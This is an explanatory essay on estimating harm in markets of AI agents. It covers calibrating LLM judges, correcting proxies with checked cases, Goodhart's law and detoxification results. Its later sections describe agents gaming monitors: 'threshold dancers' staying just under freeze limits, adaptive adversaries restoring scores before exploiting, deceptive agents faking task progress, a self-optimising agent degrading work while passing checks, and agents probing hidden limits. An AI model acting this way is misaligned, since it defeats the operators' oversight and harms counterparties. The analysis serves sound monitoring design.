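LLM judges can also output a confidence level with each verdict. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the JudgeBench benchmark, using measures that included the ECE and the Brier score. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) likewise describes judges as systematically more confident than their accuracy justifies. It proposes linear probes as a fast remedy. These simple classifiers estimate the judge's uncertainty from its internal activations. If confidence levels were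 reliable, an operator could accept the clear verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to a person or a more expensive judge.

Perspective's scores are too high nearly everywhere, while an overconfident judge gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. If the judge says "safe" with a confidence of 0.9, the implied probability of harm is 0.10, and if it says "unsafe" with the same confidence, it is 0.90. A temperature of 2 would raise the probability of harm to 0.25 for the run judged safe and lower it to 0.75 for the one judged unsafe.

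The definition of calibration that Guo and colleagues use covers all of a judge's verdicts together, so a judge that is calibrated overall can still mislead an operator. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9. Of its 80 "unsafe" verdicts, 76 are right, and of its 20 "safe" verdicts, 14 are right. It is right 90 times out of 100, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But six of the 20 runs it called safe were harmful, which is 30% rather than the 10% its confidence implies. An evaluator has to check the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately before reading a judge's confidence as a probability of harm.

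Recalibrating a judge on one task may not help with another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies corrections that are fitted on one task and applied to a different one, and treats bad transfer as a failure that can occur even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. Equal accuracy on both tasks wouldn't guarantee that a correction transfers. If a judge is right 80% of the time on each but its confidence is 0.9 on one and 0.7 on the other, a correction that lowers the 0.9 to 0.8 will probably move the 0.7 further from the judge's actual accuracy. An operator who uses a judge that somebody else calibrated on exam questions or coding problems would therefore still need checked cases from the market where the judge will be used.

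## Correcting a proxy with checked cases

An operator often needs only the share of harmful interactions in a market, and can estimate it without a trustworthy probability that each one is harmful. The operator runs a cheap proxy on every interaction, has people check a few hundred carefully, and uses those checks to work out how far off the proxy's average is. Epidemiologists have long done something similar, because quick tests for disease are also sometimes wrong.

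### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose an LLM judge flags 8% of the interactions in a market as harmful. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful interactions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. If the operator knows both, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

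With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, this is 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 40 of 1,000 interactions are harmful, the judge flags 32 of them and 48 (5%) of the 960 harmless ones, for a total of 80. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the numerator as the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is equivalent and perhaps easier to remember.

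| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 8% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 7.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0% |

Changing the specificity by three percentage points can double the estimated rate of harm or reduce it to zero, while changing the sensitivity by ten points barely affects it. This is because most interactions are harmless, so one point of specificity changes the number of flags per 1,000 interactions by about ten, and one point of sensitivity changes it by less than one. At a specificity of 0.90, the formula returns −2.9%, so the assumed error rates must be wrong. A judge that flags 10% of harmless interactions would be unlikely to flag only 8% of all interactions.

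The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate in real data. In *Why So Toxic*, Perspective flagged 7% to 8% of the replies that two chatbots gave to posts from 4chan's politics board. It flagged just under 1% of one chatbot's replies to Reddit comments about films, so its false-alarm rate on those replies can't have been much above 1%. If that rate also held for the 4chan replies, most of the flagged ones would be toxic. But Perspective probably flags harmless replies about politics more often than harmless replies about films, and a false-alarm rate of 8% could account for every flag.

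*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests among pregnant participants in an East African survey. Of 225 people tested, 12 (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers this rate to 2.4%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated in a separate study with only 32 people who did not have HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had tested positive, the corrected rate would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be below zero.

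### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula needs yes-or-no flags. A method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) also works with scores between 0 and 1, such as SWARM's estimated harm. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, trace it to work by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. For an average, it is simple:

estimate = mean proxy on all cases + mean of (label − proxy) on the checked cases

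Here the label is 1 if the checker found harm and 0 if not. Suppose the proxy averages 0.30 over 10,000 interactions and the operator has a random sample of 200 checked. The proxy takes only two values in this example, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Proxy score | Checked | Found harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 176 | 8 |
| All checked cases | 200 (mean proxy 0.31) | 24 (mean harm 0.12) |

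The estimate is 0.30 + (0.12 − 0.31) = 0.11. The checks alone would give an estimate of 0.12, and PPI lowers this by 0.01 because the checked interactions happened to have slightly higher scores than the rest.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For PPI, the squared standard error is the variance of (label − proxy) divided by the number of checked interactions, plus the variance of the proxy divided by the number of all interactions. With 10,000 interactions, the second term is tiny. In the example, PPI gives an interval of 0.11 ± 0.036, compared with 0.12 ± 0.045 from the 200 labels alone. Without the proxy, the operator would need about 315 labels to get an interval as narrow as PPI's.

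The proxy's average error of 0.19 does not widen this interval. Only variation in the error from one interaction to the next does, so a badly biased proxy can still be useful if it separates harmful interactions from harmless ones. A proxy that doesn't separate them makes the interval wider than it would be with no proxy. Here, the PPI interval would have been ± 0.050 if the interactions scored 0.75 had been no more harmful than the others. According to Song and colleagues, when the checks are a small share of the total, PPI gives a narrower interval than the labels alone if the covariance between proxy and label (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) is more than half the proxy's variance.

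PPI++ refines PPI by multiplying the proxy by a factor λ. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. Choosing the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance mostly protects against a useless proxy, although the choice is uncertain when there are very few checks.

### Corrected LLM judges

Several recent papers apply these corrections to LLM judges, mostly to estimate how often a model's answers are correct or preferred. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The raw verdicts of a GPT-4.1-mini judge gave biased win rates for all six chatbots in the study, and the correction reduced the bias for each.

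They also estimate that about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide when the specificity is 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the raw score is 0.3. This is a favourable case, because the corrected score is exactly zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. By the same formula, an interval that narrow around a corrected score of one third would take nearly 900 labels, split equally between correct and incorrect answers.

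Those labels might work better without the judge. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than 85% of the time before its corrected verdicts are more useful than the same number of human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, the most favorable case for the judge. At a true rate of 4%, their formula requires about 97%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

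Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals. They treated a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as the checked cases and repeated the split 1,000 times. For some pairs, the 90% intervals built from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so the widest covered nearly every possible win rate.

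This is good evidence for preferring PPI++ to the other two methods, but not for using a judge in the first place. The standard formula for a proportion gives intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide from 41 to 49 votes alone, so there is no sign that the judges added anything. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1.

A correction can also make a comparison between two models less accurate if evaluators use the same error rates for both. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were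 much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the formula magnified the resulting error. PPI++ with separate checks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points. An operator who measures a judge's specificity on one company's agents and applies it to another's could reverse their safety ranking in the same way.

### Choosing what to check

PPI assumes that the checked cases come from the same population as the unchecked ones. Chen and colleagues state this strictly, requiring that the choice of which cases to check not depend on the label or the proxy. Operators are likely to break this requirement because it is natural to investigate the interactions with the highest harm scores.

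In the example, if the operator checked only interactions scored 0.75, it would find harm in two thirds of them. The average correction would be 0.67 − 0.75 = −0.08 instead of −0.19, and the estimate would be 0.22, twice what it should be. The operator can still check high scores more often if every interaction has a known chance of selection and the operator weights each check in inverse proportion to that chance. Complaints can't be used as checks, because nobody knows the chance that a given victim will complain.

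The proxy must also be independent of the checks. Song and colleagues warn against "double-dipping", which here would mean fitting SWARM's weights or steepness to the 200 checked interactions and then using the same 200 to correct the result. The proxy would look more accurate than it is, and the interval would be too narrow.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the checks are old and the amount of harm has changed since. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 was checked in a month when 12% of interactions were harmful. It would have flagged 14%, so the average correction was −2 points. If harm has since fallen to 4%, the judge flags 8%, and PPI with the old correction gives 6%. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 4%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same, as Lee and colleagues explain. Among agents, those rates may change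 too, since a new model or a new kind of fraud can affect them along with the amount of harm.

### Refused offers

Rejected interactions leave nothing to label, so checks on accepted interactions can correct the toxicity rate but not the quality gap. These checks also provide little information about the share of all offers that are harmful. Suppose a market accepts 700 of 1,000 offers and 11% of the accepted offers, or 77, are harmful. Depending on how many of the 300 rejected offers are harmful, the share across all offers could be anywhere from 7.7% to 37.7%.

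Epidemiologists face refusals too. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 participants declined the test, so Edwards and colleagues gave extra weight to tested people who resembled those 19 in age, education, drinking and sex for cash. This raised the corrected rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The weighting works if the people who refused and the people who accepted have no relevant differences beyond the recorded traits.

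In a market, labels are unlikely to be missing at random, because counterparties refuse offers they suspect are harmful, sometimes on evidence that the log doesn't contain. Song and colleagues find that when labels are missing for reasons tied to the outcome, every method they tested is biased, including using the labels alone. Weighting also fails if buyers refuse every new seller, because there are then no accepted sales from new sellers to represent the refused offers. Trying out a random sample of refused offers would supply some of the missing labels, but a 5% sample of 300 refusals yields only about 15 labels, each of which has to represent 20 refusals.

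### Interactions from the same run

The intervals so far treat each check as a separate piece of evidence. Agents in one run share a history, a memory and often an underlying model, so if one interaction goes wrong, the next is more likely to. For equal groups, the usual approximation is:

effective number of checks = checks / (1 + (checks per run − 1) × correlation within a run)

If the 200 checks are ten interactions from each of 20 runs, and the proxy's errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a run, they provide as much information as about 36 independent checks (200 / 5.5). The PPI interval grows from ± 0.036 to ± 0.084, so the harm rate could be from about 3% to 19%. Checking one interaction in each of 200 runs would be far more informative for the same work, as long as interactions from long runs are given more weight.

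*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem in another field. GPT-5.4 judged whether reviewers of the same scientific paper had made similar points, in 65,704 pairs from 82 papers. On 164 checked pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. To get an interval for the corrected rate, the researchers resampled the 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, recalculating the rate each time. Because they resampled whole papers rather than single pairs, the interval accounts for the similarity of pairs within a paper. But they treated the 164 checked pairs as independent, so the interval may still be somewhat too narrow.

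An operator can draw whole runs in the same way. This won't help if the runs are linked, for example because one fraudulent seller appears in many of them. Work on LLM judges offers little further guidance, and Fiedler says his analysis doesn't cover dependent cases or adaptive data collection.

### Harm that the checker misses

All these methods correct the proxy towards whatever the checker records. If an inspector looks at each interaction after one day and half the harm takes longer to appear, the estimate will be 0.11 when the true rate is 0.22, and the interval will be just as narrow. Inspectors can also easily miss harm spread thinly over many people, such as when the seller has copied the customer data and sold it. A slower, more thorough audit of a few checked cases would show roughly how much harm inspectors miss. If it showed that they find 80% of harm and raise no false alarms,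 the estimate would rise to 0.11 / 0.80, or about 0.14.

Even a perfect correction to the average leaves the individual scores unchanged. The correction halves the estimated rate for the judge that flags 8% of interactions when 4% are harmful, but it doesn't identify which flagged interactions are harmless. An operator who blocks everything the judge flags will still block 48 harmless interactions out of every 80 flagged.

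## What happens when the score is optimised

A score corrected against checked cases stays accurate only while its relation to harm stays the same. Freezing agents with bad scores, or rewarding those with good ones, gives them a reason to change that relation. Training a model to lower its toxicity score can also change the relation, even if nobody means to cheat. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law.

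### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can destroy the relation between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional form can arise without bad intentions or unusual conditions. A score is the true value plus some error, so an operator who picks the best-scoring sellers also tends to pick those whose errors made them look less harmful than they are. Suppose the sellers' true harm rates average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the scoring errors have the same standard deviation, and both follow a bell curve. A seller who scores 0.20 then has an expected harm rate of 0.25. That seller is still a good choice, though not as good as the score indicates, and anyone who knows the size of the errors can allow for them in advance.

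Whether stricter selection helps depends on how often the score makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong version, in which it makes the true outcome worse. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. A score that is slightly wrong about every seller is therefore probably safer to select on than one that is right about nearly all sellers but badly wrong about a few skilled fraudsters, because those few will rank at the top.

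In the extremal form, selection pushes the score into a range where nobody has checked it. An operator might find that sellers with two complaints per hundred sales do less harm than sellers with five. But sellers with no complaints may not do the least harm, since some may deal only with buyers that never inspect anything. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

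The causal form comes from the operator's own actions. If the operator of a market that uses SWARM's formula removes the verifier, rejections drop to zero and the toxicity rate falls, although the work is no better. This form can also occur when the operator's action reduces harm. Moving every seller to the same, more careful model might reduce both complaints and harm. But the remaining differences in complaints would then mostly reflect how fussy the buyers are, so the complaint count would no longer separate good sellers from bad ones.

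In the adversarial form, other agents pursue their own aims. A fraudulent seller who knows that the operator trusts anyone with 20 clean sales can make 20 small honest sales and then cheat on a large one. Sometimes the operator's incentive creates the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If an operator paid monitoring agents for each fraud they reported, some might arrange frauds to report.

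A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional form doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Both points are fair. In a market of agents, most of the trouble is probably adversarial, and a seller can exploit any of the other forms, for example by seeking out buyers that never complain. The categories are still useful for choosing a remedy, because a statistical correction for random error does nothing about a seller who is studying the rules.

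### Conditions for lasting damage

A proxy can fail in any of these ways and still leave people better off than before. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) to examine when maximising a proxy does real damage. The model describes the world as a list of features, such as how happy people are or how much beauty there is. The proxy depends on only some of the features that determine the true value. Every feature takes resources, which are limited.

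Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into a measured feature and get a higher score, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the true value is x + y. In the $400 sale, x could be how thoroughly the seller cleans the customer list, which the score measures, and y could be how well it protects the customers' data, which the score does not measure. The highest true value possible within the limit is 6.64, at x = y = 3.32. A seller that maximises x alone ends up at x = 4.25 and y = 0.

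| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximising x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

The seller misses the best result in both rows, but does damage only in the top row. Neth states a condition for each outcome. The first, Minimal Balance, holds when at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum in the best feasible state. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best. The second, Actual Balance, holds when some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A market meets this second condition if sellers already take reasonable care of customers' data and careless handling would outweigh any gain in tidiness.

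Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a different condition, Compactness. Roughly, it requires that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or push the true value below any given level. Neth objects that this shows only that damage would follow if the unmeasured features could fall far enough, and they may not be able to. Compactness also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

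Maximising x instead of the true value loses 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 of that value, so the operator should be willing to sacrifice up to 2.39 to measure and maximise the true value.

The result concerns the long run and can't be used to predict how soon a particular score will fail. Neth acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction and mostly leaves out uncertainty. The result does suggest looking for damage in anything that takes effort but doesn't affect the score. For example, SWARM's signals contain no direct measure of customers' privacy.

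### Training a model to score as less toxic

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test at DeepMind of what happens when developers optimise a toxicity score. The researchers tried three ways to lower the toxicity of a language model trained on a large collection of web pages. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before training, they removed pages that Perspective scored above a cut-off, keeping only 22% of the pages at the strictest setting. They also had the trained model write up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier, based on the language model BERT, scored below 0.01. The third method, called PPLM, uses a small classifier to steer the model's internal activations away from toxic text as it writes.

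They measured the results with RealToxicityPrompts. The figures are the probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The ratings improved along with the scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But with strong measures in place, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

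The share of false alarms can rise without the classifier getting worse. Suppose it flags 80 toxic and 20 harmless texts out of every 1,000, so 20% of its flags are false alarms. If training removes nearly all the toxic texts, it might flag 4 toxic and 15 harmless ones, and the share rises to 79%. A developer who keeps lowering the score after that will mostly be teaching the model to avoid harmless words.

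The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose to about the level of an unfiltered model a third the size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this decline may come from training on so few pages, though Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting. Training on a random 22% of the pages would help separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which pages the filter removed.

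A lack of data is a less convincing explanation for why the loss rose more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for text about the women. Loss also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

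Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. The strictly filtered model's probability of toxicity, as measured by Perspective, was still 0.22 after prompts in African-American English and 0.14 after the others. Human raters gave its continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The raters found no clear difference, although with 100 continuations per group they could have missed a small one. A developer who relied on Perspective might have tried to remove a gap that came mainly from the classifier.

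Loss is an imperfect measure of the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter which accepts at least one text in 100 cannot raise the per-token loss on a 100-token document by more than −ln(0.01) / 100, or about 0.046. That limit holds even if the filter blocks nearly everything the model writes about women, so a small rise in loss is weak evidence that a filter treats groups equally.

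Other studies support the warning about minority groups. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues, also from 2021, which found that filters of this kind disproportionately remove text by and about those groups. The claimed progress over earlier methods is less certain. Welbl and colleagues report a sixfold reduction from the best previous score on toxic prompts, 0.49, but they copied the 0.49 from Gehman and colleagues' paper. Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective could therefore account for part of the difference. Comparisons with DeepMind's own unfiltered model probably don't have this problem.

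Neth cites stronger evidence of harmful over-optimisation from a different setting. Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models against a simplified reward and found that the proxy kept improving while the true value eventually fell. Welbl and colleagues found no such fall in human toxicity ratings. In their study, as in Neth's model, the damage was to things the score didn't measure.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

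Welbl and colleagues chose BERT for the output filter so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the same text. But they used Perspective to filter the training pages because it matched the benchmark most closely. Hartmann and colleagues argue that similar overlap is common in much of the field. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label datasets, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled.

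Deleting the documents a classifier flags hides its errors. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, 50 of them toxic. The classifier flags 30 of the toxic documents and 40 harmless ones, many of which are in a dialect it misclassifies. A developer deletes all 70, leaving the 20 toxic documents that the classifier missed.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 930 |
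| Toxic documents | 50 (5%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| Documents the same classifier flags | 70 (7%) | 0 |

The filter cut the share of toxic documents by more than half, but by the classifier's count it removed all of them. The 20 that remain are the ones the classifier does not detect, and a model that learns to write like them will get an excellent score. The classifier also cannot detect the loss of the 40 harmless documents, because a model that never writes in that dialect never triggers a false alarm.

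Hartmann and colleagues conclude that circular grading rewards errors instead of catching them. Their reasoning is sound, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative, so nobody knows how much the practice distorted published results. The human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected suggest that circular grading exaggerates improvements, though some of the improvement may be real.

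An operator could build the same loop into a market by training agents on the interactions with the highest soft labels and then grading them with soft labels too. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents*, which grew out of work on clinical text, warns that systems that tune themselves can appear to improve by learning to ignore a rare class. A judge that tunes itself for accuracy could learn to ignore rare harmful interactions by calling every interaction safe.

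### The case for soft labels

Aiersilan and Savitt argue that soft labels expose gaming that pass-or-fail tests miss. Their main evidence is a simulated agent that optimised itself over 20 epochs and 579 interactions. It went through phases they call farming, drifting and degraded, and cut its costs by 98% while the quality of its work declined. Its acceptance rate and benchmark pass rate stayed high enough to satisfy every pass-or-fail test. The soft metrics, including the toxicity trend, quality gap, variance in quality and shift in the score distribution, all detected the decline.

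The invented example below shows how this could happen. In it, all of an agent's interactions at a given stage have the same soft label p.

| Stage | p | Share passing a cut-off of 0.5 | Share passing a cut-off of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 0.70 | 100% | 0% |
| Late | 0.55 | 100% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the operator sees no change. With a cut-off of 0.8, the operator sees the first decline but not the second. Soft labels have an advantage over binary ones because the average of p shows both declines, and the operator doesn't have to guess where they will occur.

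However, the experiment does not show that the soft measures caught the agent because they were soft. The toxicity trend and the distribution shift compare an agent with its own past, while an acceptance rate checked against a fixed standard does not. An operator using only binary labels would also have caught the agent in the table by plotting the share of interactions above 0.8 over time. An operator who noticed that the agent's costs had fallen by 98% might have caught it too. A fairer test would follow soft and hard measures over the same period, and would include honest agents whose work becomes harder, to find out how often each measure raises a false alarm. Aiersilan and Savitt don't report such a comparison.

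Soft labels are also misleading when the signals used to compute them are misleading. In SWARM, a deceptive agent that achieves nothing can still get a p above the baseline market's average of 0.70. If it draws no complaints and keeps its counterparties fully engaged, it gets a proxy score of 0.6 and a p of about 0.77. If it could also fake its task progress, its p would reach the maximum of 0.88.

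Soft labels preserve information that a cut-off would discard, but any two interactions with the same signals still get the same p, whatever really happened. Aiersilan and Savitt cite Goodhart's law as a reason to avoid binary targets, yet the law applies equally to p once agents earn more by raising it. Under the default weights, raising engagement from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to the proxy score, as much as raising progress from 0 to 0.5. If a full clean-up of the customer list costs the seller $300, half of one costs around $150, while a few friendly messages cost almost nothing. A seller that maximises p will therefore send the messages first.

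### Agents that stay just inside the limit

SWARM's threshold dancers are agents that try to do as much damage as they can without being frozen. In the scenario with three threshold dancers, two honest agents and three cautious agents, toxicity was 0.353 and no simulation run met all the success criteria. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that binary thresholds create boundaries that agents can exploit.

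The paper is inconsistent about where the boundary was. The discussion describes agents just below a freeze limit of about 0.35, but the configuration tables give this scenario a limit of 0.80. The 0.35 limit belongs to the strict scenario. An appendix gives a third account, in which the dancers aim for a p slightly above the limit.

| Source of the limit | Estimated harm of a threshold dancer |
|---|---|
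| Discussion: toxicity limit of about 0.35 | Just under 0.35 |
| Configuration tables: toxicity limit of 0.80 | Just under 0.80 |
| Appendix: p slightly above a limit of 0.80 | Just under 0.20 |

Aiersilan and Savitt are very unlikely to have meant the last reading, since it would give the dancers a lower estimated harm than honest agents, who average 0.258. The market's toxicity of 0.353 doesn't show which of the other two readings is right, because it also covers the other five agents. Readers therefore can't tell whether the dancers stayed close to the limit or well within it.

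The scenario is also weak evidence against binary labels themselves. SWARM's circuit breaker acts on running toxicity, which is an average of soft labels, so the dancers were exploiting a penalty that starts abruptly at a threshold. A penalty that rose steadily with estimated harm would give agents no threshold to stay just below, though they could still reduce it by gaming the signals.

An agent can stay under a limit on average toxicity by mixing harmful interactions with good ones. Suppose the limit on running toxicity is 0.35, a good job has an estimated harm of 0.16, and a crude fraud has one of 0.75. A seller that does three good jobs for every fraud averages (3 × 0.16 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.31 and never gets frozen. If the good jobs are worth $20 each and the frauds $400, then $400 of every $460 it takes in is stolen. SWARM includes a related type, the adaptive adversary, which responds to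 being frozen by doing useful work for a while to restore its score, then returns to exploitation.

### Hiding or varying the measure

An agent can't easily aim at a limit it doesn't know, but it can look for the limit by trial and error, especially if one owner runs many accounts. Each trial can halve the range where the limit might be, so seven trials can locate a fixed limit between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

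The operator could draw a new limit at random in each epoch, say between 0.25 and 0.45. An agent that hovers at 0.34 then has a 45% chance of being frozen in any epoch. An honest agent at 0.258 has only a 4% chance in each epoch, but over 20 epochs it has a 56% chance of being frozen at least once. Secrecy also hurts honest agents, because their owners can't find out what to improve or contest a mistake.

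Neth considers changing the proxy over time, or requiring good results on several proxies at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a proxy can lead to the best outcome if it is continually updated to track the features that currently matter most and least, and the features left out stay constant. But this requires measuring every feature and knowing how much each contributes to true value, and an operator who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A set of proxies is more practical and harder to game than a single one, but it doesn't protect features that none of the proxies measure.

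### Random audits

A random audit has two advantages over a hidden score: the auditor looks for the harm itself, and an agent can't predict which interaction the auditor will choose. Whether audits deter fraud depends on the penalty. Suppose the operator audits 5% of sales and an audit detects 80% of frauds, so each fraud has a 4% chance of being caught. If a seller gains $400 from a fraud, the total penalty, including the refund, must exceed $400 / 0.04 = $10,000 for fraud to lose money on average. An owner who can abandon the agent's account may never pay that penalty.

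SWARM's results provide almost no evidence about deterrence, since toxicity stayed at about 0.30 at every audit rate. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the deterrent effect may be saturated at low rates, or that penalties need to be stronger. But if the effect were saturated, toxicity would have fallen between no audits and a 5% audit rate, and it didn't. Stronger penalties wouldn't help either while the agents follow fixed scripts and can't respond to them.

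Sellers can game audits as well. If inspectors visit one day after a sale, a seller can choose frauds that take a week to become detectable. Varying the delay would make this riskier for the seller, but some results would take longer to arrive.

### Separate tools and early stopping

Hartmann and colleagues ask that a measuring tool be independent of what it evaluates. In the example with 1,000 documents, an independent classifier that also recognises 60% of toxic text would flag about 12 of the 20 toxic documents left behind, while one with exactly the same blind spots would flag none. A classifier with a different name or developer is not necessarily independent. The BERT filter that Welbl and colleagues used was trained on a comment dataset whose creators included people at Jigsaw, so it may well have shared some of Perspective's errors. Human ratings are a better final check, although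 people disagree about toxicity and their time is expensive.

Neth also discusses a more modest strategy of optimising a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when harm is delayed. A decline may also have causes other than the optimisation, such as a new group of fraudsters who would have arrived anyway.

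Regular audits could help an operator detect when scores improve but harm doesn't fall. Suppose a market's average estimated harm falls from 0.30 to 0.20 after the operator starts rewarding good scores, while random audits of 200 interactions find harm in 12% both before and after. The agents have probably learned to score better without doing less damage. However, audits of that size each have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so they can't rule out a modest but real improvement.
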